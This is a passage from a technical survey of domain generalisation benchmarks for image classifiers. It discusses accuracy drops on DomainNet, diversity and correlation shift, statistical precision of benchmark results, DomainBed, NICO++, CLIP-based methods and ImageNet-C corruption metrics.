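Infographics have the second lowest cross-domain accuracy but the smallest drop in percentage points from in-domain accuracy, while real images have the highest cross-domain accuracy and the second largest drop. In-domain accuracy on infographics is only 34.5%, so it has fewer points to lose. As a share of in-domain accuracy, infographics lose slightly more than sketches, clipart, paintings and real images. By either measure their shift looks ordinary, and their low cross-domain accuracy comes mostly from images that are hard to label. Quick drawings are the opposite, since the network learns them well when it trains on them, but almost nothing it learns from other domains carries over.

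The contrast does not depend on the choice of network. The drop on infographics is 17.5 points with AlexNet and 11.7 with ResNet-152, and the drop on quick drawings is about 56 points with both. The contrast also does not depend much on using a single source domain. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* reports 18.8% on infographics and 12.2% on quick drawings for ERM with a ResNet-50 and five source domains. There is no matching in-domain figure, but if a ResNet-50's in-domain accuracy falls between those of AlexNet and ResNet-101, the drops are roughly 9 to 16 points on infographics and 55 points on quick drawings.

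Peng and colleagues argue that DomainNet is difficult mainly because it has so many classes, which may explain why its scores are low overall. All six domains have the same 345 classes, so the number of classes cannot explain why scores differ between them.

### In-domain accuracy as a ceiling

Accuracy drops measure the shift correctly only if in-domain accuracy equals the best accuracy a model could achieve on the target domain. Li and colleagues explicitly make this assumption, which is a reasonable starting point, but the best achievable accuracy on the target can be higher or lower than in-domain accuracy.

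In-domain accuracy underestimates what is achievable on a target domain when that domain has few training images or the network is weak. On OfficeHome's artworks, the domain adaptation method of Venkateswara and colleagues matched the 45.0% accuracy of their simple in-domain classifier, although it trained on labelled photographs and had no labels for the art. Across the four OfficeHome domains, the in-domain classifier averaged 56.3%, while the fine-tuned networks discussed earlier averaged 65.5% on domains they had not trained on. The 56.3% therefore reflects the limits of one classifier trained on little data, and is weak evidence of how recognisable the images are.

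It can also be too high, because in-domain training lets a model learn things about the target that it could not learn from other domains. These include how common each class is and quirks of the collection, such as the near-duplicate faces in Caltech-101, which can end up on both sides of a random split. A network may also need different features for different domains. *Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance for In and Out of Domain* (2020) describes a method that learns a separate mask for each source domain to select the features used there. On DomainNet, applying the matching mask to each image clearly improved in-domain accuracy. An unseen domain has no matching mask, so domain generalisation could not be expected to recover that part of in-domain accuracy.

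Human accuracy on the same images might be a fairer ceiling, and measuring it would at least show how many infographics have a label nobody could guess. Without that measurement, in-domain accuracy is still useful, provided that in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy come from the same network with the same pretraining. The uncertainty is too small to affect the contrast between quick drawings and infographics, whose drops differ by more than 40 points. It matters more for the other domains, whose drops are within nine points of one another.

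### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Two shifts of the same size can need different remedies. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift. In diversity shift, the test data contain features that were absent from training, such as pencil lines when a classifier was trained on photographs. In correlation shift, familiar features no longer go with the same labels.

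Their definitions start from features that do not determine the label, such as colour, background or drawing style. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values of these features that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}}\left|p(z)-q(z)\right|dz$$

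$$D_{\text{cor}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_{y}\left|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\right|dz$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift is the share of images with features that the other distribution lacks, averaged over the two distributions. If all training images are photographs, all test images are sketches, and their style features never overlap, diversity shift is $\frac{1}{2}(1+1)=1$. Correlation shift adds up how much the probability of each label $y$ for a given feature value $z$ differs between the two distributions. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either distribution.

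NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in different surroundings, contains an example of correlation shift. In Ye and colleagues' version, 790 of the 820 training images with snow show vehicles, but only 10 of the 100 test images with snow do. A classifier that has learned to associate snow with vehicles will do badly on the test images, even though many of its training images contained snow. Suppose the background is the only feature with a misleading association of this kind. Given snow, the probability of "vehicle" falls from 0.96 to 0.10, a change of 0.86, and the probability of "animal" rises by the same amount. The probabilities change just as much for the other three backgrounds (forest, beach and grass), and each of the four covers a quarter of the images in both sets. Correlation shift is therefore $\frac{1}{2}(0.86+0.86)=0.86$, and diversity shift is zero because every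 background occurs in both sets.

With real images, someone has to estimate the features first. Ye and colleagues train a network to guess whether an image comes from the training or the test set, which is also how the A-distance works, but the network receives the label too. They reduce each image to eight features and estimate how densely the images from each set fill this feature space. Regions where one set is practically absent count towards diversity shift, and changes in the labels elsewhere count towards correlation shift. The network sees every class equally often, so differences in class frequency should matter less than in the PACS divergence. These are some of their estimates:

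| Dataset | Contents | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | four image styles | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | six image styles | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome | four image styles | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO | animals and vehicles against changing backgrounds | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | faces, with hair colour as the label and a changing link to gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Colored MNIST | digits with a changing link to colour | 0.00 | 0.55 |
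| ImageNet-R | renditions of ImageNet classes, compared with ImageNet | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | a new set of photographs, compared with ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The style-based benchmarks contain almost only diversity shift. DomainNet has far more images than PACS, but its estimated shift is smaller and of nearly the same kind. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) describes DomainNet's range of shifts as broader than that of PACS. Both can be true, because a broader collection may include pairs of fairly similar domains. Moving from PACS to DomainNet adds many classes but little correlation shift, which is a problem for the argument that larger datasets give a more realistic test. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) notes that most available datasets contain diversity shift, including sets of satellite images from different continents and tissue samples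 from different medical centres.

It is less clear which kind of shift dominates in VLCS. Ye and colleagues mention it as an example of diversity shift but give no estimate for it. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists it among datasets for which earlier work had shown that diversity shift dominates, but Ye and colleagues' table does not show this for VLCS. All four VLCS domains consist of photographs and share many backgrounds and viewpoints, so some of the shift may well be correlation shift, such as differences in how often a street or a living room appears with each label.

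The estimates are rough. The PACS value varied between 0.56 and 0.97 depending on the held-out domain and the random split, and one run with a different network gave 2.68, although the definition does not allow values above 1. NICO's estimate of 0.24 is far below the 0.86 calculated above, presumably because the network's features capture the background imperfectly. Even odder, the shift in ImageNet-R was estimated to be mainly correlation shift, although it compares photographs with drawings and paintings, much as PACS does. This is possibly because the method has to estimate a separate feature density for every class, which is unreliable when a class has few images, as in ImageNet-V2, which has only ten per class. The zeros for PACS and OfficeHome are more believable than the exact values of the other estimates.

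The estimates also do not measure difficulty, as Ye and colleagues point out. In their experiments, ERM with a ResNet-18 reached 81.5% accuracy on PACS and 63.3% on OfficeHome, although the estimated shift in PACS is nearly five times as large. Accuracy is lower on OfficeHome because it has many more classes to confuse.

The distinction is useful mainly for comparing algorithms. Ye and colleagues tested ERM and 15 specialised methods on four datasets with diversity shift (PACS, OfficeHome, a set of wildlife photographs and a set of tissue images) and three with correlation shift (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO). A method gained a point for each dataset on which its accuracy was above ERM's margin of error and lost a point for each on which it was below. Only five methods beat ERM on either group:

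| Method | Score on diversity shift | Score on correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| ERM | 0 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |

No method beat ERM on both groups. This suggests that a ranking on PACS or OfficeHome is a poor guide to performance under correlation shift, though the point system makes the evidence look stronger than it is. ERM's margin of error on PACS rounded to 0.0, so a method with 81.6% gained a point over ERM's 81.5%. VREx and GroupDRO got their positive scores only from the coloured digits, and were level with ERM on the photographs in CelebA and NICO.

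A separate test on ImageNet-V2 gives better support. Ye and colleagues trained four methods on ImageNet and tested them on the new photographs, where they had estimated a large correlation shift. ERM scored highest at 32.4%, followed by CORAL at 31.9% and SagNet at 31.0%. RSC, which had tied for the best score under diversity shift, came last at 28.3%.

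## What changes with more images, classes and domains

In Ye and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, a difference of 0.1 percentage points on PACS was enough to decide whether a method had beaten ERM. Whether such a small gap is meaningful depends partly on how many images, domains and classes the benchmark has. More images make the measured accuracies more precise, and more domains make them a better guide to untested domains. More classes make the task harder and can change which method performs best.

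### More images

The accuracy on a test set depends to some extent on which images the dataset's makers happened to collect. Suppose a trained network would classify a fraction $p$ of all possible images in a domain correctly, and the $n$ test images are an independent random sample of them. The measured accuracy then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is roughly how far it typically lies from $p$. About 95% of the time, the distance is less than two standard errors.

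PACS has 1,670 photographs, and ERM classified 97.2% correctly, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.972\times 0.028/1670}\approx 0.004$, or 0.4 percentage points. ERM's accuracy on the 3,929 sketches was 79.3%, which gives a standard error of 0.6 points. This is larger, even though there are more sketches than photographs, because the standard error grows as accuracy approaches 50%. Clipart, the smallest domain in the original DomainNet, has 48,837 images, and ERM's accuracy of 58.1% gives a standard error of 0.2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on only 80% of each domain's images, which makes all these standard errors about 12% larger.

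DomainNet's Clipart domain has 29 times as many images as the PACS photographs, but the standard error of its accuracy is only about half as large. Four times as many images would normally be enough to halve the error, but accuracy is lower on Clipart, which offsets much of the gain from the extra images. The PACS results were already fairly precise by this measure.

PACS often gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on a single class than DomainNet does. Peng and colleagues report an average of 141 images per class in DomainNet's clipart domain, so at 58% accuracy the standard error for one class is about 4 points. PACS averages 357 images per class in each domain, which gives a standard error of about 2 points at 85% accuracy. PACS is therefore better for measuring how well a model recognises guitars, for example, but it can't test the hundreds of DomainNet classes it lacks.

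Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs. Across DomainBed's three repetitions, the standard error of ERM's accuracy was 1.0 points on the PACS sketches and between 0.1 and 0.4 points on the six DomainNet domains. Larger source domains probably help reduce this variation too, because accuracy depends less on which images end up in the training set.

### More domains

None of this tells a researcher how accurate the same training procedure would be on a fifth style of image. For that, the relevant sample is the set of domains, and PACS has four. ERM's accuracies on them are 84.7, 80.8, 97.2 and 79.3, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. The standard error of their mean is

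$$\frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}}\approx 4.1$$

percentage points. With so few values, the 95% interval has to be wider than two standard errors on either side, and it runs from about 73% to 98%. Perfect knowledge of the accuracy in each domain, from an unlimited supply of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, would lower the 4.1 by about 0.02.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the four domains as random draws from a population of domains, as Blanchard and colleagues did with patients. If they are just four styles that were easy to collect, accuracy on them may be a worse guide to accuracy on a fifth than we would expect from the 4.1.

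DomainNet is much larger than PACS, but its average accuracy is twice as uncertain when used to predict accuracy on a new domain. ERM's accuracies on DomainNet's six domains range from 12.2% on quick drawings to 59.6% on real images, with a standard deviation of 20.3 points and a standard error of 8.3. To bring the standard error down to one point, a benchmark would need about 66 domains that vary as much as those in PACS, or more than 400 that vary as much as those in DomainNet.

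Most papers test only whether one method beats another. For that comparison, researchers can subtract one method's accuracy from the other's in each domain, then average the differences. Photographs are easy for both methods and sketches are hard for both, so most of the variation between domains cancels out. CORAL, for example, penalises a network if the mean and covariance of its features differ between source domains. On PACS, CORAL's accuracy minus ERM's is +3.6 points on paintings, −0.8 on cartoons, +0.3 on photographs and −0.5 on sketches. The average of these differences has a standard error of 1.0 points, a quarter of the standard error of ERM's own average.

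The following table applies the same calculations to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results for all four datasets. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset | ERM's average accuracy | Standard error from limited test images | Standard error for a new domain | CORAL minus ERM | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 | +1.3 | 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 | +0.7 | 1.0 |
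| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 0.4 | 5.9 | +2.1 | 0.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 0.1 | 8.3 | +0.6 | 0.2 |

CORAL's lead over ERM is about the same on PACS and DomainNet, but it is smaller than its standard error on PACS and almost three times its standard error on DomainNet. DomainNet is therefore better for comparing two methods, although its average is a weaker guide to performance on a new domain. CORAL's lead may be overstated, because CORAL had the best overall average of the 13 alternatives to ERM, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is.

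### More classes

Peng and colleagues tested how the number of classes affects domain adaptation. They trained several methods with paintings as the source domain and real images as the target, raising the number of classes in steps from 20 to 345. Every method did well with few classes, but their accuracies fell at different rates as the number grew. Self-ensembling, which trains a network to match the predictions of a running average of its own earlier versions on unlabelled target images, was the best method with few classes but the worst beyond 150. The pattern was similar for three other pairs of domains.

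With all 345 classes, self-ensembling classified 28.4% of the real images correctly. The same type of network reached 55.0% when trained only on the paintings, so adaptation roughly halved its accuracy. Self-ensembling had previously scored about 99% on ten digit classes and 92% on 12 object classes. It was the worst of the tested methods on the larger problem, but a researcher who relied on those small benchmarks would have chosen it.

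The number of classes may not explain all of this result. Self-ensembling ran on ResNet-152, while four of its competitors used the older AlexNet and two used ResNet-101, so its early lead, though not its later collapse, may come from the larger network. Peng and colleagues also kept the training settings from each method's original paper, and settings that suit ten digits may be wrong for 345 kinds of object. Each added class also brought its own images and more pairs of classes that a classifier could confuse. The number of pairs rises from 21 with seven classes to 59,340 with 345, including "cup" and "mug".

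The experiment is also about domain adaptation, where a method that learns from its own guesses on target images can reinforce its mistakes, and more classes lead to more wrong guesses. Domain generalisation methods never see target images during training, so they cannot fail in quite this way. DomainBed provides the best early evidence on whether their ranking also changes on a larger benchmark.

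### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because papers on domain generalisation used different networks, data splits and tuning procedures, so that nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better method. They implemented 14 algorithms, counting ERM, and ran all of them on seven datasets under the same conditions. Besides VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, these were:

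- Terra Incognita, which has 24,788 photographs of ten classes of wild animal, taken by automatic cameras at four locations.
- Rotated MNIST, which has 70,000 handwritten digits turned by six different angles.
- Colored MNIST, which has 70,000 digits whose colour is linked to the label in a different way in each domain.

Each algorithm got 20 random hyperparameter settings for every target domain, and they applied all three selection rules. The whole study took 58,000 trained models. These are the accuracies with training-domain validation, in order of the average over all seven datasets:

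| Method | What it adds to ERM | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | matches the mean and covariance of features between domains | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| SagNet | randomises image style and keeps the content | 77.8 | 86.3 | 68.1 | 40.3 | 67.2 |
| Mixup | trains on blends of images from different domains | 77.4 | 84.6 | 68.1 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
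| MLDG | rehearses the move to a new domain during training | 77.2 | 84.9 | 66.8 | 41.2 | 66.7 |
| ERM | nothing | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| MTL | gives the classifier a summary of each domain as a second input | 77.2 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 40.6 | 66.2 |
| DANN | learns features from which a second network cannot tell the domain | 78.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 38.3 | 66.1 |
| ARM | like MTL, with a separate network to summarise the domain | 77.6 | 85.1 | 64.8 | 35.5 | 66.1 |
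| RSC | discards the most active features during training | 77.1 | 85.2 | 65.5 | 38.9 | 66.1 |
| CDANN | like DANN, but within each class | 77.5 | 82.6 | 65.8 | 38.3 | 65.6 |
| VREx | penalises differences in loss between domains | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 33.6 | 65.6 |
| IRM | seeks features for which one classifier is optimal in every domain | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 33.9 | 65.4 |
| Group DRO | gives more weight to domains with larger errors | 76.7 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 33.3 | 64.8 |
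| MMD | matches feature distributions by a different measure from CORAL's | 77.5 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 23.4 | 63.3 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average, and that no improvement was statistically significant. ERM also beat the best published results on VLCS (77.5% against 75.9%) and OfficeHome (66.5% against 65.5%). On PACS, the best published result was 87.8%, for RSC, more than two points above their ERM result. When they ran RSC under the same conditions as ERM, it reached 85.2%, slightly less than ERM.

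The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, four times CORAL's lead. Some earlier papers used ResNet-18, which helps explain why a carefully tuned ERM could beat their results.

DomainBed's results do not quite support the conclusion many researchers drew from it, that nothing beats ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state the one-point limit for all three selection rules, but with leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL scored 65.0% and ERM 63.2% in their own results, a gap of 1.8 points. The seven-dataset average also includes Rotated MNIST, where every method scored between 97.6% and 98.2% and none could gain much. On the four datasets in the table, CORAL leads by 1.2 points on average. A significance test based on three repetitions will miss most real differences of about a point.

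Many methods also ended up near ERM because most of them add a penalty to it, and the random search could choose a penalty so weak that the method behaved like ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point this out and present their result as specific to one experimental setting. It shows that the advantages reported up to 2020 were mostly not robust, but it doesn't rule out a method that does better than ERM.

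### Why some methods fail on DomainNet

The best and worst of the 14 methods are 3.7 points apart on PACS and 18.1 points apart on DomainNet. On PACS, MMD reached 84.6% and Group DRO 84.4%, both about a point below ERM's 85.5%. On DomainNet, ERM reached 40.9%, Group DRO 33.3% and MMD 23.4%. The PACS results gave almost no sign of these failures. The failures have different causes, not all related to size, so they are weaker evidence for larger benchmarks than they appear.

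MMD's 23.4% has a standard error of 9.5 points over the three repetitions. Two repetitions at about 33% and one at about 4% would produce these figures, so one repetition probably failed outright. Even the oracle selection rule, which uses labelled target images, gave only 23.5%, so the problem must lie in training rather than model selection. CORAL, which also matches features between domains, had the highest DomainNet score, so this approach can work on a large dataset.

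Group DRO's result varied little between repetitions (standard error 0.2), so chance cannot explain it. A likely explanation is how the method weights difficult domains. After each training step, it multiplies the weight of every source domain by $e^{\eta L}$, where $L$ is the current loss on that domain and $\eta$ is a small number, 0.01 by default. If one domain's loss is 0.5 higher than another's for 1,000 steps, its relative weight grows by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148. On PACS, a network can learn all the source domains almost perfectly, so the losses become small and the weights change little. DomainNet's infographics stay hard however long the network trains, so Group DRO would give most of the weight to images with dubious labels.

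The accuracies on individual domains fit this explanation. Group DRO loses only 7% of ERM's accuracy when infographics are the target domain and therefore not in the training data (17.5% against 18.8%), compared with 13% to 28% when they are among the source domains. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, for instance by removing the infographics from DomainNet.

IRM and VREx also fell to about 34%, with standard errors of almost 3 points. Oddly, both did even worse with the oracle rule, at 28.0% and 30.1%. Under that rule, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could evaluate only the final version of each model. The other rules probably gave better results because they let them select earlier versions, before accuracy declined late in training.

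Tuning may have contributed to all four failures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the same search ranges for PACS and DomainNet, and the ranges for Group DRO and MMD did not include settings that would switch the methods off. They checked whether more tuning would help ERM on PACS, but 100 settings gave 85.2%, no better than 20. A similar check for MMD or Group DRO on DomainNet would have been more informative. DomainNet exposed a real weakness in Group DRO and unstable training in MMD, IRM and VREx, but its scores do not show how well these methods would perform with careful tuning.

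### NICO++ and the number of domains

If the number of domains is the main limit on what a benchmark can show, the obvious remedy is to collect more. Zhang, He and colleagues tried this with photographs in *NICO++*, which has 80 classes, half of them animals and the rest plants, vehicles and other objects. Its domains are contexts instead of art styles. Ten apply to every class: grass, water, autumn, rock, sand, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each class also has ten domains of its own, such as an action, a colour, a camera angle or an accompanying object.

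Zhang and colleagues filled these categories by searching the web for more than 32,000 word combinations, such as "dog sitting on grass". They downloaded over a million images and kept 232,400 on which two annotators agreed about both the class and the domain. That is an average of about 145 images per combination of class and domain, roughly half DomainNet's average.

Ten shared domains are an improvement on four or six, but some of them overlap. A photograph of a horse on grass in October could belong to the grass, autumn or outdoor domain. The domains specific to each class add variety, but they cannot serve as a common target domain for all 80 classes.

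Zhang and colleagues also changed the protocol. They used six of the shared domains, training on four and testing on the other two, and did this three times so that each domain was a target once. ERM's accuracy ranged from 71.0% on water to 82.3% on grass.

The six accuracies give a standard error of 2.0 points for a new domain, half that of PACS. The error is smaller mostly because the domains are more alike, since all contain photographs, so it applies to new photographic contexts but not to sketches.

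Results on NICO++ also vary less between training runs. Across three random seeds, ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points, compared with 0.57 on DomainNet and 0.82 on PACS. Choosing the model using target-domain images raised ERM's accuracy by 0.39 points on NICO++, 0.46 on DomainNet and 2.66 on PACS, so this improper selection method improves results less on the larger datasets.

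Zhang and colleagues attribute this stability to low concept shift, meaning that the right label for a given image changes little between domains. They estimate concept shift by training one network on the source domains and one on the target, then measuring how often the two disagree. The larger of their two estimates is 0.19 for NICO++, 0.54 for PACS and 0.61 for DomainNet. But two networks can disagree about a sketch of a dog because one has never seen a sketch, even though the right label is "dog" in both domains. The measure therefore mixes changes in labelling with failures to generalise, and the number of images may explain the stability just as well.

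Zhang and colleagues tested 19 alternatives to ERM, and several beat it by more than a percentage point. ERM averaged 77.4%. CORAL averaged 78.6% and beat ERM in all six domains. The best method, an ensemble of averaged networks called EoA, reached 79.2%. A model trained on images from the target domains reached 89.3%, so EoA closed less than a sixth of the gap between ERM and that model.

MMD and Group DRO, which failed on DomainNet, scored level with ERM on NICO++, at 77.3% and 77.5%. NICO++ has over 20 times as many images as PACS and more than ten times as many classes, so a large dataset alone does not make these methods fail. NICO++ also has no domain as hard to label as DomainNet's infographics, which fits the explanation for Group DRO given above.

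### Weight averaging and MIRO

There is stronger evidence that some methods published after DomainBed beat ERM. SWAD averages a network's weights over many training steps instead of keeping the weights from a single step. The average tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and this may also make the network less sensitive to a change of domain. On NICO++, SWAD reached 78.9%, 1.6 points above ERM, with a standard error of 0.2 points on the difference. It beat ERM in every domain, by 1.1 to 2.2 points.

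SWAD's advantage over ERM was less consistent in two harder versions of the test, in which different classes have different training domains. SWAD scored 1.4 points higher than ERM when Zhang and colleagues assigned domains to classes at random, but 1.0 points lower when they reserved some domains for training only.

MIRO penalises the network for moving away from its pretrained features during fine-tuning, because those features are often good already. How much this helps probably depends on what the network learned in pretraining. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that start from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image with a short description of every class.

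MIRO scores 95.6% on PACS, 82.2% on VLCS, 84.8% on OfficeHome and 60.5% on DomainNet. SWAD scores 91.4% on PACS and 79.1% on VLCS. Fine-tuning CLIP with ERM and then averaging the resulting weights with the original ones is a simple alternative that does about as well as MIRO or better, with 96.7%, 83.3%, 85.1% and 60.2% on the same four benchmarks, in that order. These figures do not all come from the same experiments, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. CLIP without any fine-tuning scores 96.2% on PACS, more than either SWAD or MIRO, so PACS leaves very little room for a new method to show an improvement.

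### A larger test for CLIP

Li, Min and colleagues concluded that the usual benchmarks have too few classes and images to evaluate models such as CLIP, and built a larger one, ImageNet-DG, in December 2025. It combines ImageNet with four existing test sets that share its classes: ImageNet-V2 (new photographs), ImageNet-R (renditions), ImageNet-S (sketches) and ImageNet-A (natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify).

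The source domains are always ImageNet's training images, ImageNet-S and ImageNet-V2. There are three targets:

| Target | Classes | Target images | Available source images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 7,500 | 272,075 |
| ImageNet's evaluation images | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,342,056 |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 30,000 | 271,103 |

ImageNet-DG leaves more room for improvement than PACS. CLIP averages 62.6% on ImageNet-DG without fine-tuning. With 16 training images per class, ERM with weight averaging reaches 66.2%, and adding Li, Min and colleagues' own method, GuiDG, raises this to 67.9%. On PACS, the same addition raises accuracy from 96.7% to 97.6%. GuiDG trains a separate set of prompts (the text inputs that describe each class) for each source domain, then learns how to combine them.

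The larger gain is only partly in domain generalisation, because one of the three targets comes from a distribution that the model trained on. ImageNet's training images are a source domain, and its evaluation images are that target. It improved most, by 2.1 points, compared with 1.9 on ImageNet-R and 1.3 on ImageNet-A. The source images are also less varied than one would expect from their number, because about 95% are ordinary ImageNet photographs. With 16 images per class, the experiments use only a small fraction of the source images.

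ImageNet-DG has up to 134 times as many source images as PACS has images in total, and up to 143 times as many classes, but one fewer target domain. ERM with weight averaging scores 48.9% on ImageNet-A, 70.7% on the ImageNet evaluation images and 78.9% on ImageNet-R. If these three count as a sample of domains, the standard error of the estimated average accuracy on new domains is 9 points, more than twice the figure for PACS.

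## How ImageNet-C measures robustness to image corruption

ImageNet-DG has only three target domains, because someone has to find and label the pictures for each new domain. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided this work when they built ImageNet-C by writing programs to degrade photographs that already had labels. This turned one set of photographs into 75 test conditions.

### Construction

The photographs are the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The programs apply 15 types of corruption, in four groups:

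- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which scatters stray coloured pixels.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom, the last of which imitates a camera moving quickly towards the object.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- Digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

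Each type has five severities. Most of the programs add random variation, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) reports 50,000 images for each combination of type and severity, or 15 × 5 × 50,000 = 3.75 million test images in total, but these show only 50,000 different scenes. A network that misclassifies a photograph in light fog will probably misclassify it in heavy fog too, so the copies add much less information than 3.75 million separate photographs would.

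Hendrycks and Dietterich let researchers train on ImageNet and any other data, but discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to say so. They wanted to measure how well networks handle corruptions they were not trained on, and earlier experiments had found that training a network on one type of blur does not prepare it for others. Researchers may still use augmentation, which means randomly changing the training images, whether by ordinary cropping and mirroring or with distortions outside the test set.

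ImageNet-C has four extra corruptions for tuning, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changed colour saturation. They serve the same purpose as validation domains in domain generalisation. But in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) point out that speckle noise looks much like Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur looks much like defocus, and they do not expect the extra set to work well as a check on unfamiliar corruptions.

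### Corruption error and mCE

The corruption error of a classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$ is the sum of its error rates $E$ at the five severities $s$, divided by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Researchers usually give it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better.

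AlexNet misclassifies an average of 60.7% of JPEG-compressed images over the five severities. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 77% for JPEG compression, which means its average error rate is 77% of AlexNet's, or 0.77 × 60.7% = 46.7%.

Part of this advantage has nothing to do with compression, because ResNet-50 is also better on clean photographs. Its error rate there is 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. The relative corruption error removes this part by subtracting each network's clean error first:

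$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

For JPEG compression, this is (46.7 − 23.9) / (60.7 − 43.5) = 22.8 / 17.2, or about 133%. The published value is 132%, and the difference comes from rounding in the inputs used here. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed images, but compression raises its error rate by more percentage points.

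The same thing happens across all 15 corruption types. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. A network can therefore improve on mCE even if its accuracy falls more steeply under corruption, because it starts from a higher accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

That conclusion depends on measuring the fall in percentage points. AlexNet has less accuracy to lose because it starts at 56.5%. On JPEG images, both networks lose 30% of their clean accuracy. Across all 15 corruption types, the average error rate calculated from the published figures is about 61% for ResNet-50 and 79% for AlexNet, so ResNet-50 loses 49% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet loses 63%. By this measure, robustness had clearly improved. Some larger networks of the time did better on both official scores. ResNeXt-101, for instance,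 had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to make easy and hard corruptions comparable, but it also gives them different weights. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise and 56.5% of brightened images. One more percentage point of error therefore adds 1.08 points to the corruption error for impulse noise and 1.77 points for brightness, so mistakes on brightened images count 1.6 times as much, or 3.8 times as much in the relative version.

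These weights come from the errors of a 2012 network and don't measure how much each corruption matters in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by their approximate real-world frequency. But the score counts frosted glass and JPEG compression once each, even though JPEG files are surely far more common than photographs taken through frosted glass.

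### Controlled changes compared with new domains

A network's failures are easier to explain on ImageNet-C than on PACS, because a corrupted photograph keeps the original's scene and label. If a network recognises a guitar in the original but not in a copy with motion blur, the blur caused the error. Researchers can also raise the severity step by step to see where a network starts to fail.

The label stays correct only while the object remains visible. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses ImageNet-C images, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich report no human accuracy on their images, so it is unclear how much of the error at severity 5 a better network could avoid.

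The disadvantage of this control is that the programs change only colours, textures and fine geometry, not what is in the picture or where the photographer stood. ImageNet-C therefore cannot show whether a network would recognise a painted guitar. Separate tests are needed to find out whether its scores predict accuracy on naturally collected photographs.

Testing many types of corruption is still useful because it can reveal side effects that a benchmark with noise alone could miss. When Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from every image before ResNet-50 classified it, the mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter also erased fine detail from images with other types of corruption.

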